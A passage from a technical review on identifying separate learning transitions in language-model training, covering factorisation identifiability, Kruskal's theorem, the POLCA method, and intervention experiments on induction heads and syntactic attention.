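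These conditions fail when a short transition happens entirely within a long one. Let $a$ and $f$ be the loading and time profile of the long transition, and $b$ and $g$ those of the short one. For any number $c$,

$$af+bg=a(f+cg)+(b-ca)g.$$

The analyst can therefore find when the short transition happened and what the long one changed, but not what the short one changed. This could easily happen in language models, where an abrupt change may occur during a slow general improvement. Assuming the long transition is smooth would help, because any nonzero $c$ adds a bump or a dent to the long transition's time profile.

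Sigmoids also have no sharp beginning or end. If two transitions have the same width $w$ and midpoints a distance $d$ apart, neither can ever progress more than $e^{d/w}$ times as fast as the other. When the midpoints are three widths apart, the earlier transition can move up to 20 times as fast as the later one, so there is a period when it is nearly the only one moving. When they are one width apart, the limit is 2.7 times, and there is no such period. Sawall, Kubis and colleagues consider periods with only one component unlikely in real spectra that contain noise or a drifting baseline (*Multivariate curve resolution methods and the design of experiments*).

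A separate measurement of one transition can also narrow the range of solutions. In *A chemometric study in the area of feasible solution*, Sawall, Schmode and colleagues (2018) measured concentrations during a titration by fluorescence and combined them with the absorption spectra to reach a unique solution. In a model with two transitions, the analyst might measure the first one's time profile directly, for example by tracking how strongly the attention heads match repeated text. Removing that profile from every output leaves only changes proportional to the second transition's loading, which shows what the second transition changed.

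### A third axis

The conditions become much weaker if the analyst measures the same outputs at the same checkpoints under several conditions, such as different datasets or training runs. The data then form a three-way array, or tensor:

$$Y_{ijs}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}A_{ik}F_{kj}C_{sk}.$$

Here $C_{sk}$ is the strength of transition $k$ in condition $s$. A transition's strength can vary across conditions, but its loading and time profile must stay the same.

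Suppose Early has half its strength in a second condition, while Late is unchanged. In the true description, the loss on repeated text then falls by 0.1 × Early + 0.8 × Late. In the alternative, only Late affects repeated text, so this curve should be a multiple of the one in the first condition, 0.2 × Early + 0.8 × Late. The two curves are not multiples of each other, which rules out the alternative. A matrix $T$ must now fit both conditions, and if the two transitions change strength by different factors, the only matrices that do are those that relabel or rescale the transitions.

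Kruskal's theorem gives a general condition. The Kruskal rank of a set of vectors is the largest number $k$ such that every choice of $k$ of them is linearly independent. Let $k_A$, $k_F$ and $k_C$ be the Kruskal ranks of the loadings, time profiles and strengths. The decomposition is unique, apart from relabelling and rescaling, if

$$k_A+k_F+k_C\ge 2K+2,$$

as *Border rank=rank for Kruskal tensors and a Kruskal's theorem for skew decompositions* (2026) states in a slightly different form. For ten transitions with independent loadings and independent time profiles, $k_A$ and $k_F$ are both 10, so $k_C$ only has to be 2. Two conditions are enough, as long as no two transitions change strength by the same factor. If the outputs contain only six independent mixtures of the ten loadings, $k_A$ is at most 6 and the theorem requires at least six conditions.

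Kruskal's condition is sufficient but not necessary, as *A concise proof of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2009) notes. A necessary condition is that all three Kruskal ranks are at least 2, according to *Kruskal's theorem* (2009). With more than three axes, as when datasets and runs are both included, the sufficient condition becomes $\sum_j(k_j-1)\ge2K-1$ in *A generalization of Kruskal's theorem on tensor decomposition* (2021).

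Chemists have done this. Tauler, Marqués and Casassas (1998), in *Multivariate curve resolution applied to three-way trilinear data*, gradually changed the acidity of a salicylic acid solution and recorded its fluorescence at three excitation wavelengths. They recovered the spectra and concentrations without ambiguity. They had first checked that the tensor model was suitable by joining the three data matrices along one axis, then along the other, and examining the rank of each joined matrix. If the model holds, neither rank exceeds the number of components.

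The closest equivalent for a training run is to test the same checkpoints on several datasets, so that each transition has the same time profile in every dataset. But each transition's loadings must also be proportional across datasets. If a transition helps twice as much with names in code as in news, it must also help twice as much in code with every other output. An analyst can check this with the same rank test.

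### Seeds that shift the timing

Training runs with different random seeds are less suitable as a third axis. If a sigmoid comes half a width later in one run than in another, the two curves differ by up to 12% of the transition's height. For a transition of half a nat, this is 0.06 nats, six times a noise level of 0.01. The tensor model can only change a transition's strength between runs, so fitting the shift takes a second component, and an analyst who counted components would mistake one transition for two. The false component has the same loading as the real one, but its time profile rises and then falls, like the slope of the sigmoid.

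Using different seeds may not help even if they don't shift the timing of transitions. If every run learns the same skills equally well, each transition has the same strength in every run, so $k_C$ is 1 and the runs are only repeated measurements. To help separate the transitions, seeds would have to change their strengths but not their timing, and in practice they may do the opposite.

If all transitions in a run are early or late by the same factor, the analyst can realign the runs by shifting them on a log scale. If each transition shifts by a different amount, the analyst needs a more flexible model. Mullen and van Stokkum place several runs side by side, with shared loadings and separate time profiles for each run. Chiappini, Pinto and colleagues, in *Multivariate curve resolution-alternating least-squares and second-order advantage in first-order calibration*, mention handling such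 timing differences as an advantage over tensor models.

However, this brings back the rotational ambiguity, because the same $T$ can change the common loadings and every run's time profiles without affecting the fit. Shifted timing can still reduce the ambiguity if Late comes much later in one run. Early is then the only transition under way for part of that run, and the loading found in that period applies to all the runs. This requires outputs that mean the same thing in every run. The loss on a fixed token meets this requirement, but the activation of a particular neuron does not, because that neuron may have a different role in each run.

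### Two cases of failure

If two transitions have the same time profile $f$, their contribution to the data is

$$a_1f+a_2f=(a_1+a_2)f.$$

If two transitions follow the same time course, the analyst can determine only the sum of their loadings, however many outputs are measured. Chiappini and colleagues note that in chemical data with this kind of overlap, the two-factor model never has a unique solution. Conditions that change the strengths of the two transitions by different factors would reveal that there is more than one, because the combined loading would vary between conditions. These conditions would not show what each transition changed, because the outputs and conditions then form a two-way matrix with its own rotational ambiguity. To separate the transitions, the analyst needs a run or experiment in which one shifts in time relative to the other.

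If instead the loadings are proportional, with $a_2=ra_1$, the data become

$$a_1f_1+a_2f_2=a_1(f_1+rf_2).$$

Every output follows the same curve, so the limits for fitting a single curve still apply, and additional outputs only reduce the noise. Separating two equal transitions one width apart, when the width is unknown, requires a height-to-noise ratio of 250 with one output and 25 with 100 outputs that change equally and have independent noise. If the transitions were half as far apart, the analyst would need about 16 times as many outputs to separate them at the same height-to-noise ratio.

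### Angle between loadings against distance in time

Most pairs of transitions fall between these extremes, with loadings at an angle $\theta$ and midpoints a distance $d$ apart. Fisher information shows how the two quantities trade off. Suppose two transitions have the same known width $w$, unknown midpoints, and unknown loadings of equal length $h$. The training run has $q$ checkpoints per width, long flat stretches before and after the transitions, and independent noise with standard deviation $\nu$ in each output.

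1. Moving a midpoint slightly changes the outputs by the transition's loading times the slope of its sigmoid.
2. The analyst could confuse part of this change with an error in the loadings that moves some of an output's fall from one transition to the other. Such an error adds a multiple of the difference between the two sigmoids, so that part carries no information about the midpoint.
3. Let $m$ be the sum of squares of what remains of one transition's slope, per unit of loading and per checkpoint in a width. Let $n$ be the corresponding sum of products for the two transitions. The information matrix for the two midpoints, measured in widths, is

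$$J=\frac{qh^2}{\nu^2}\begin{pmatrix}m&n\cos\theta\\n\cos\theta&m\end{pmatrix}.$$

4. Inverting it gives the smallest variance that an unbiased estimate of either midpoint can have. With $\delta=d/w$, the result for small distances is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}\approx\frac{\nu^2}{qh^2}\cdot\frac{120}{\delta^2\left(\sin^2\theta+\tfrac{2}{35}\,\delta^2\cos^2\theta\right)}.$$

The next table gives the standard errors, in widths, from the exact calculation for loadings of length 0.5 nats, noise of 0.01 nats and ten checkpoints per width.

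| Distance between midpoints | θ = 0° | θ = 10° | θ = 30° | θ = 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5w | 1.17 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.14 |
| w | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| 2w | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

When two transitions are half a width apart and their loadings are proportional, the error is more than twice the distance between them, so the estimates are useless. An angle of 30° between the loadings reduces the error to about half the distance. When the transitions are two widths apart, the angle matters much less.

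When the angle $\theta$ between the loadings is large, the error is proportional to $1/(\delta\sin\theta)$, so doubling $\sin\theta$ makes up for halving the distance $\delta$. When the loadings are nearly proportional, the error grows as $1/\delta^2$. The scaling changes at about $\tan\theta=0.24\,\delta$, which is 13° for transitions one width apart and 7° for transitions half a width apart.

Even when the loadings are at right angles, the error grows as the midpoints get closer, because the analyst has to estimate the loadings from the same data. If these loadings were known, the error would be 0.015 widths at any distance. Not knowing the widths increases the error further, from 0.07 to 0.27 widths when the loadings are at right angles and the midpoints are one width apart.

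### Outputs that carry the same mixture

Chemists call the fraction of a component's signal that it doesn't share with the others its selectivity. Chiappini and colleagues give a formula for it that, with two components, reduces to $\sin\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their loadings. With three or more components, large angles between pairs don't guarantee high selectivity. For example, three loadings at 0°, 60° and 120° in the same plane are well separated in pairs, but each is a weighted sum of the other two, so all three have a selectivity of zero. The unshared part of a signal can also shrink towards the noise level as components are added, according to the trade magazine Spectroscopy (2025).

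In the earlier example, word pairs have loadings of 0.8 on Early and 0.2 on Late, and repeated text has loadings of 0.2 on Early and 0.8 on Late. The angle between the loading vectors of Early and Late is 62°, and the part of Early's vector that it doesn't share with Late has length 0.73. Adding 98 outputs like names, with loadings of 0.5 on both transitions, reduces the angle to 10° and increases the length of the unshared part only to 0.85. If the 100 outputs were instead 50 like word pairs and 50 like repeated text, the angle would stay at 62° and the unshared part would have length 5.1.

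Having outputs that mix the two transitions in different proportions also helps against noise shared by all the outputs of a checkpoint. Subtracting the fall on repeated text from the fall on word pairs removes any fluctuation that affects both equally, and leaves 0.6 × (Early − Late). Subtracting one output like names from another removes both transitions along with the fluctuation, because the two outputs mix the transitions in the same proportions.

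## What have finer measurements and interventions recovered in small models?

When extra outputs don't separate two transitions, an analyst can split the change in each output by the direction in which the parameters moved. Kangaslahti and colleagues developed POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation) to do this. They assume that a model's parameters move in a characteristic direction when it learns a skill. The loss change due to movement in that direction should then show when the model learned the skill, even on a token that depends on several skills.

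### How POLCA works

1. **Choose the directions.** At each of a series of checkpoints, the researchers compute the Hessian of the training loss. This matrix of second derivatives describes how sharply the loss curves in every direction. They set aside the directions already chosen, find the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue among the rest, and add it to the list. The result is a basis, a set of directions at right angles to one another.
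2. **Allocate the loss change.** Between two neighbouring measurements, the parameters move by $\Delta\theta_t$. The part of the loss change on token $x$ that belongs to direction $b$ is approximately

$$\langle b,g_t(x)\rangle\,\langle b,\Delta\theta_t\rangle+\tfrac12\,\lambda_t(x,b)\,\langle b,\Delta\theta_t\rangle^2,$$

where $g_t(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on that token and $\lambda_t(x,b)$ is its curvature along $b$. If the slope along $b$ is −0.5 nats per unit, the curvature is 4 and the parameters move 0.02 units, the allocated change is −0.0100 + 0.0008 = −0.0092 nats.

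3. **Add up the changes.** The running total for one token and one direction is the token's projected loss. The researchers discard directions along which the average projected loss rises over training. For each remaining direction, they also discard the tokens whose own projected loss rises.
4. **Cluster the curves.** For each direction separately, a standard algorithm groups tokens with similar projected-loss curves and leaves outliers unassigned. A token can therefore belong to different clusters in different directions.

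Computing the curvature for every token would take too long, so the researchers estimate it by multiplying the average curvature along $b$ by the change in the token's gradient along $b$, divided by the change in the average gradient. This approximation barely affects the curves, because the first term alone gives nearly the same ones.

### Carrying in an addition model

Kangaslahti and colleagues first tested POLCA on a three-layer transformer with 9 million parameters that learns to add three-digit numbers. They trained it for 10,000 steps and added a direction to the basis every 200 steps, for a total of 50. At regular intervals, they measured the loss on 5,000 digits from the answers to 1,250 sums. The interval is 20 steps in the main text but 5 in the list of settings.

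The researchers knew each digit's position in the answer and whether it received a carry from the column to its right. The four positions have clearly different loss curves, so clustering the ordinary loss curves is enough to recover them. Carries are harder to find, and the next table compares how well several kinds of curve recover them. Homogeneity is the share of digits in the best cluster that received a carry. Recall is the share of all carries that this cluster contains, not counting outliers. A breakthrough is hidden if the researchers date it to after step 1,000, when the average loss has levelled off.

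| Curves clustered | Highest homogeneity | Recall | Clusters with a hidden breakthrough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact loss | 0.514 | 0.771 | 0 |
| Change in exact loss | 0.524 | 0.958 | 0 |
| Squared gradient along each direction | 0.664 | 0.947 | 0.284 |
| Loss change allocation (LCA) | 0.792 | 0.772 | 0.019 |
| POLCA, first term only | 0.948 | 0.767 | 0.307 |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 0.736 | 0.355 |
| POLCA, random directions | 0.902 | 0.655 | 0.031 |
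| POLCA, checkpoints in random order | 0.856 | 0.699 | 0.304 |

POLCA is based on an earlier method, LCA, which uses individual parameters as directions. The directions here are the 50 parameters that are largest at the end of training.

If the digits in the sums are uniformly random, about 47% of the tens and hundreds digits in the answers receive a carry. The homogeneity scores cover only clusters whose carries fall mostly in those two columns. A score of 0.514 therefore means that the exact loss barely separates carries, whereas POLCA's best cluster consists almost entirely of carries.

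The comparison still gives POLCA an advantage because the score is a maximum, and POLCA can produce clusters in up to 50 directions while the exact loss provides only one attempt. LCA allows as many attempts as POLCA, so it is the fairer comparison. POLCA's second and third best clusters score 0.946 and 0.903, so its top score is not an isolated result. But the researchers chose the clustering settings and the Hessian basis because they worked best on this task.

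For each direction, the filter in step 3 removes an average of 2,361 of the 5,000 digits. The researchers conclude that any one direction is irrelevant to learning many of the examples. If each digit's change were equally likely to be positive or negative, the filter would remove about half of the digits, close to the actual figure. The filter also guarantees that every remaining curve shows an overall improvement, so that improvement is not evidence that the direction corresponds to a skill.

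### Are the hidden breakthroughs abrupt?

To date a breakthrough in a curve $f$, Kangaslahti and colleagues use a formula that also appears in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*:

$$\arg\max_t\;[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)]-[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)].$$

This is the time at which the slope increases most, with $\Delta$ set to 100 steps. Every curve, however gradual, has such a time. Suppose a projected loss follows a sigmoid with its midpoint at step 4,000 and a width of 1,000 steps. Its slope changes fastest at about steps 2,700 and 5,300. Both are after step 1,000, so the curve would count as a hidden breakthrough even though it takes 4,400 steps, nearly half the run, to go from 10% to 90% of its total change.

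The formula finds the start of a change in a rising score, such as accuracy. But as printed, it finds the end of the change in a falling loss, where the curve levels off. Unless the researchers reversed the sign in their calculations, some breakthroughs dated to after step 1,000 may have begun earlier.

The criterion also uses the average time across a cluster's tokens. If 80% of the tokens changed at step 200 and 20% at step 5,000, the average would be step 1,160, and the whole cluster would count.

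Barez and colleagues use "phase transition" broadly, to include continuous changes. The figure of 0.355 is compatible with transitions in this sense, but it does not show that they were abrupt. The plotted curves are better evidence of abruptness, because some clusters have visibly sudden changes in projected loss while their exact loss stays smooth. Fitting a transition width to each curve would test directly whether the changes are abrupt.

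### Another basis can give other transitions

Suppose a model's parameters move one unit in direction $p$ at step 1,000 and one unit in a perpendicular direction $q$ at step 3,000. The loss on one token falls by one nat per unit along $p$ and does not depend on $q$, so it falls only once, at step 1,000. The next table gives the allocated changes in two bases. The first is $p$ and $q$, and the second is the same basis rotated by 45°, with $r=(p+q)/\sqrt2$ and $s=(p-q)/\sqrt2$.

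| Direction | Change at step 1,000 (nats) | Change at step 3,000 (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| p | −1 | 0 |
| q | 0 | 0 |
| r | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| s | −0.5 | +0.5 |

Both bases give the correct total at each step, but an analyst who looked only at direction $r$ would find a sharp drop at step 3,000, when the loss on this token did not change. This is the same rotational ambiguity as in matrix factorisation, with gradients as the loadings and movement along each direction as the time profile. If the exact loss on a token is smooth, an abrupt change in one direction must be small or cancel against changes in other directions.

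When POLCA uses 50 random directions as its basis, its best cluster still has a homogeneity of 0.902. Tokens with similar gradients have similar projected losses in any direction, so the carry clusters probably reflect a gradient pattern specific to carrying. The token clusters in the quantization model also rest on similar gradients. The carry clusters are not evidence that the model learned to carry abruptly.

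The hidden breakthroughs depend on the basis, since their share drops from 0.355 to 0.031 when random directions replace the Hessian ones. The Hessian may pick out directions in which real transitions occur, or it may favour late movement, because many of its directions come from late checkpoints, when the loss curves sharply along them. When Kangaslahti and colleagues built the basis from the same checkpoints in random order, the share fell only to 0.304. This test can't distinguish the two explanations, because the shuffled basis still contains directions from late checkpoints.

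The researchers consider the best basis an open question. They point out that one Hessian direction could combine several concepts, and that non-orthogonal directions might separate them more cleanly.

### POLCA on Wikipedia text

Kangaslahti and colleagues also applied POLCA to a three-layer language model with 40 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. Every 200 steps, they measured the loss on 12,600 tokens. They report starting with 30 directions, although the listed interval of 750 steps between new directions would give at most 19 in a run of this length. On average, the filter removed 53% of the tokens for each direction.

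Nobody knows the true skills in ordinary text, so the researchers could not calculate a homogeneity score. Instead, they labelled each cluster by the parts of speech of its tokens and of the three tokens before each one. A label counted as simple if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70% of the cluster in at least one of these four positions. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. Without the corresponding figure for random directions, it is hard to tell how impressive this is.

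Some of the clusters are quite specific. In one, the model predicts "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename a preceding noun moves opposite to the loss on similar phrases that don't, such as items in a list. Clustering the exact loss curves revealed only one fairly simple skill, completing multi-token nouns, and no breakthroughs except very early in training. The researchers refined the labels by hand using the ten examples closest to each cluster's centre, so the labels describe typical members better than whole clusters.

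The method would be harder to use on larger models. Hessian eigenvectors require a lot of computation, and less frequent checkpoints would give the clustering less information. The allocation formula also assumes that the loss is nearly quadratic between measurements, a much safer assumption over 20 or 200 steps than over the 1,000 steps between most Pythia checkpoints.

### What moving one midpoint adds

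To separate two transitions with the same time profile, an experiment has to change when one of them happens.

Let transitions A and B have loadings $a$ and $b$ and the same time profile $f$. The original run gives $(a+b)f(t)$. If an intervention delays B by $\delta$ and changes nothing else, the new run gives $a f(t)+b f(t-\delta)$. The difference between the two runs is

$$b\,[f(t)-f(t-\delta)],$$

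which is proportional to B's loading in every output.

Suppose transitions A and B both have a midpoint at step 3,000 and a width of 200 steps. A lowers the loss by 0.8 nats on word pairs and 0.2 nats on repeated text, while B lowers it by 0.2 and 0.8 nats. In the original run, both losses fall by one nat along the same curve. If B comes 400 steps later in a second run, the two runs' losses differ by up to 0.09 nats on word pairs and 0.37 nats on repeated text. These differences have a ratio of one to four, the same as B's loadings (the amounts by which it lowers each loss). The calculation works for a time profile of any shape.

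The weak point is the assumption that nothing else changes. If delaying B also delays A, the difference between the runs mixes both loadings. If the runs end with different losses, the intervention has changed what the model learns as well as when. But equal final losses don't prove that the model followed the same path, since it may have learned a different, equally good solution. The analyst also needs several seeds for each condition, because transition times may differ by chance.

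### Clamping parts of an induction circuit

Singh and colleagues used interventions to separate the formation of an induction head into parts. Their two-layer transformer is given two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a third image from one of the same classes. The labels change from sequence to sequence, so the model must find the matching image in the context and copy its label. At first it learns to guess between the two labels, and its accuracy stays at about 50%. The loss then drops and accuracy rises to nearly 100%.

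The researchers repeated the training with parts of the circuit clamped, meaning they supplied the correct activations for those parts from the first step. The model had to learn only the rest.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | Everything else | Similar |
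| First-layer step | Matching and copying | Sharper drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying | First-layer step and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| First-layer step and copying | Matching | Close to exponential |
| First-layer step and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential |

Singh and colleagues explain this pattern with a toy model whose output is a product of three learned quantities. In the simplest version, the circuit has strength $u=abc$, the target is 1, and each factor follows the gradient of the squared error. If the free factors start out equal and any clamped factor is 1, then

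$$\frac{du}{dt}=1-u,\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=2u(1-u),\qquad \frac{du}{dt}=3u^{4/3}(1-u)$$

for one, two and three free factors. With one, the strength rises immediately. With two, it follows the sigmoid of the deep linear network. With three, the plateau is longer still. If each free factor starts at 0.1, the circuit reaches half strength after 0.6, 2.3 and 9.1 units of time.

The effects of these three subcircuits multiply, so the circuit as a whole has a loading, but no fixed share of it belongs to copying or matching. More frequent checkpoints therefore could not have separated the subcircuits into three overlapping transitions. The sum-of-sigmoids model would correctly fit a single transition, but the fit would not show that the transition has three parts.

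Changing the data can slow the learning of one part without slowing another. Increasing either the number of image classes or the number of labels delayed the drop in loss, so the ordinary loss curve could not show which part was responsible. The clamped runs showed that more classes slowed the learning of matching but not copying, while more labels slowed copying but not matching.

Clamping also changes the path of training, since no ordinary model starts out with a perfect first layer. In another experiment, the researchers trained the model with only one of its eight second-layer heads active. Each head could learn the task alone, but more slowly than the full network, and the heads did not learn in the same order they emerged when trained together. For example, the second head to emerge in the full network was the third slowest when trained alone. The time a part takes to learn in isolation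 therefore does not reliably predict when it will emerge in a normal run.

Removing parts after training avoids this problem but can miss redundant ones. In the finished model, removing any one head except the strongest had almost no effect. Yet the other seven heads together reached about 98% accuracy, roughly the same as the strongest head alone.

### Removing mechanisms and layers

Researchers can also test a mechanism by building a model that lacks it. *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?* (2025) studies a three-layer transformer that learns slowly for 400 steps and then improves abruptly at about step 800. It proposes that a random-guessing mechanism causes the slow phase and that a mechanism for following the links in sequence causes the jump. To test this, it uses a three-parameter model that contains only the second mechanism. If the slow phase disappears and the jump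 remains, both hypotheses gain support. Such a test can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a jump, but not that it caused the jump in the full transformer.

Changing the architecture is a coarser test. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) finds the same four phases of behaviour across many variations in architecture and data, but a one-layer model lacks two of them, as expected from an analysis of the circuits behind those two phases. Since both phases disappear together, the comparison separates them from the other two but not from each other. In one data variation, a phase appeared in the training loss but not in a measure of similarity to the ideal prediction, so a transition that seems to vanish after an intervention may still be visible in another measurement.

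### Two strategies that share a circuit

Some transitions can't be moved independently because they use the same parts of the network. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer on a similar image task, but with fixed labels. The model could either copy the label of the matching image or memorize which label belongs to each class. It first learned to copy, then later switched to a hybrid strategy, in which it used the memorized labels to choose between the two labels in the context.

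The researchers tested the two strategies separately. In one test, they swapped the labels of the two images, so that copying and memory give different answers. The tests showed that the strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, while the balance shifted from copying to memory. Accuracy on ordinary training examples could not have shown this, because both strategies give the right answer there.

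To find which layer the switch happened in, they combined weights from different checkpoints of the same run. When they put the final second layer into earlier checkpoints, the models behaved almost like the original checkpoints at every point after the initial drop in loss. When they kept the first layer from one checkpoint and took the second from later ones, the switch went no further than it had at the first layer's checkpoint. The switch therefore happened in the first layer. Combining checkpoints doesn't change the course of training, but it works only if layers from different times remain compatible.

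The strategies compete for the first layer but share the second. In this setup, copying could not emerge quickly unless the hybrid strategy was developing at the same time, so blocking the hybrid strategy to observe copying alone would also delay copying. Changing the data so that the query image was identical to one of the images in the context worked better, because the model then no longer favoured the hybrid strategy in the long run and copying persisted.

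### Suppressing syntactic attention in BERT

In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen and colleagues applied an intervention to BERT, a more realistic language model. In normal training, BERT's attention between grammatically related words rises abruptly as the loss drops steeply, and its accuracy on BLiMP starts to climb soon afterwards. The researchers wanted to know whether the rise in accuracy depends on the earlier rise in attention.

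They added a penalty to the training loss:

$$L=L_{\text{original}}+\lambda\sum_{\text{related pairs }(i,j)}\left(\max_{\text{heads}}\alpha_{ij}+\max_{\text{heads}}\alpha_{ji}\right).$$

Here $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention from word $i$ to word $j$, and an automatic parser identifies the grammatically related pairs. The penalty uses the maximum over all heads and layers, so concentrating syntactic attention in a single head doesn't avoid it. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses syntactic attention and a negative one promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds. Random guessing would score 0.50 on BLiMP.

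| Syntactic attention | Loss, step 100,000 | BLiMP, step 100,000 | Loss, step 300,000 | BLiMP, step 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 | 1.55 | 0.75 |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 2.17 | 0.77 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 1.76 | 0.62 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 1.55 | 0.76 |

When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention throughout training, neither transition was clearly visible. When they suppressed it only at the beginning, they could change when it emerged, and the rise in BLiMP accuracy still came after it. If the two transitions had been independent, the timing of the rise in accuracy would not have changed. This is good evidence that the grammatical abilities depend on syntactic attention or something closely tied to it. The dependence is only partial, because the suppressed model still scored well above chance.

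Passive observation had suggested the opposite, because the strength of syntactic attention did not correlate with BLiMP accuracy across 25 normally trained BERT models. Both results can be true if a model needs a certain amount of syntactic attention but doesn't benefit from more, since all 25 models may have had enough.

The intervention also produced a new transition. Under suppression, the loss began to drop at about step 6,000, earlier than in normal training, as the model learned to use more distant context. If the researchers removed the penalty well before this point, syntactic attention emerged sooner and more strongly than usual. If they removed it afterwards, the usual jump in syntactic attention never came. Removing it during the new transition produced the worst models on every measure. The penalty therefore affected which transitions took place, as well as moving a midpoint.

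The penalty may have affected more than syntax. Grammatically related words are often close together, so it also discourages attention to nearby words. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty could have affected a related factor. Penalising attention to equally close but unrelated words would help rule this out.

Under suppression, the model's ability to predict a missing word improved first in long passages and then in progressively shorter ones. In normal training, it seemed to improve for all lengths at once. But the normal transition came later in training, when the researchers were saving checkpoints less often. They caution that the improvements may have been consecutive there too, and only looked simultaneous because of the gaps between checkpoints.

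### Two penalties in small GPT-2 models

Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used the same syntactic penalty and added one against induction heads. They wanted to explain why a language model's predictions match human reading times best early in training and less well later. On three of four reading datasets, the best match came at about the time both syntactic heads and induction heads formed, across model sizes and batch sizes.

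They date each kind of head to the first checkpoint at which its score exceeds a threshold. Random fluctuations affect this date less than they affect the point of greatest acceleration, but the rule assigns a date even when the change is gradual. In their own models, each early checkpoint comes at twice the token count of the previous one, so two kinds of head that form between the same two checkpoints appear to form at the same time.

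Removing individual heads from trained models did not explain the worsening match with reading times. Some removals had an effect, but no correlation between a head's type and the effect of removing it remained significant after correction for the number of tests. In two-layer GPT-2 models trained with the penalties, the syntactic penalty generally improved the final match, while the penalty on induction heads had mixed results.

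These results suggest that the two kinds of head affect later training differently, even though they form at about the same time. But the results don't fully separate the effects, because the match still worsened in many of the penalised models. Aoyama and Wilcox point out that the penalties may have suppressed the heads without suppressing everything else that changes with them, such as the model's growing ability to memorise. To attribute a difference to one kind of head, an experimenter would also have to check that penalising it didn't change the other kind or when it formed.

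## Do separate stages remain identifiable in large language models?

Experiments on small models can use dense checkpoints, repeated runs and interventions, but for models with billions of parameters, researchers usually have one training run and a few dozen public checkpoints. There are two opposing expectations about what they should find.

Scale can blur transitions. A larger model probably learns more skills over the same run, which raises saturation. If a model ten times as large learned ten times as many skills in the same number of steps, saturation would rise tenfold. Longer training also raises saturation. In the quantization model with $\alpha=0.4$, a model learns about 5.2 times as many skills in a run ten times as long. But on a log clock, extending a run from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000 adds only a third more room, so saturation rises almost fourfold.

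Alternatively, we might expect a few broad stages to persist, because many skills depend on the same mechanism or become useful at the same point in training.

| | Blurring | Shared stages |
|---|---|---|
| Number of transitions | Rises with model size | May also rise, but the midpoints form a few clusters |
| Width | Individual widths stay the same, and their sum has no distinct periods | A stage is much wider than a single transition |
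| Spacing | Gaps between neighbours shrink throughout the run | Gaps are small within a stage and large between stages |

Suppose a model goes through 100 transitions, each with a log width of 0.1, and their midpoints are spread over a tenfold range of steps, or 2.3 log units. The average gap between midpoints is 0.023, far below the 0.263 needed for two peaks. Nobody could distinguish the individual transitions in the total loss, but an analyst could still date the whole group.

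Adding transitions can make a stage easier to identify. If midpoints are otherwise random, the number in a given period varies by about the square root of its average, which is 32% of the average when the average is ten and 3% when it is a thousand. Accidental clumps therefore become smaller relative to the total as transitions are added, while a real stage keeps its share.

### Word frequency first, context later

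*Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) provides the broadest evidence on model size. It covers 1,418 checkpoints from models including Pythia at 14 million to 12 billion parameters, two sizes of GPT-2, and small models with two architectures other than the transformer.

They compared each model with n-gram models, which predict a word from the $n-1$ words before it. A unigram model knows only how common each word is, while a 5-gram model uses the previous four words. At each checkpoint, the researchers fitted a linear regression to the log-probabilities that the language model gave to about 78,000 words in context:

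$$\log p_{\text{model}}\approx\beta_0+\beta_1\log p_{\text{unigram}}+\beta_5\log p_{\text{5-gram}}+\beta_s s.$$

Here $s$ is the similarity in meaning between the word and its context, and all variables are standardised. In the first phase, $\beta_1$ rises sharply from about zero while $\beta_5$ dips slightly below zero. In the second, $\beta_1$ falls and $\beta_5$ rises. In the third, the coefficients change more slowly and begin to settle. All the models go through these phases in the same order.

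The three predictors explain the most variance in word-level behaviour when $\beta_1$ is highest, at 86% to 98% depending on the model. The share then falls sharply, but stays above half even for the largest models. Each of these figures applies to a single checkpoint, so they don't measure how well three phases describe training.

The boundary between the first two phases is easy to find because $\beta_1$ changes direction there. Suppose one transition raises $\beta_1$ by 1 and a later one lowers it by a fraction $c$, both with width $w$ and with midpoints a distance $d$ apart. Late in training, the second sigmoid moves almost $e^{d/w}$ times as fast as the first. The coefficient therefore turns down eventually if $c\,e^{d/w}>1$, or

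$$d>w\ln(1/c).$$

For $c=0.6$, this is about half a width, whereas two equal transitions in the same direction must be 2.63 widths apart to produce two peaks in the slope. Measurements that one change raises and the next lowers are therefore especially useful for separating stages.

The number of phases is less certain because it depends on the predictors. When Michaelov and colleagues compared the models with each n-gram model separately, the correlation peaked first for the one-word model, then for the two-word model, and so on up to five words. A model that gradually used longer contexts could produce these peaks without separate transitions. The researchers identified the phases from the shape of the coefficient curves and did not fit an alternative without phases. The checkpoints come from about 80 training runs, with fewer than 20 per run on average, which is too few to measure the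 width of a narrow change.

The results across model sizes favour shared stages, since $\beta_1$ falls more and $\beta_5$ rises more in larger models. The timing is less consistent. Larger Pythia models generally enter the phases earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of the two GPT-2 models enters them later.

### Do different seeds agree?

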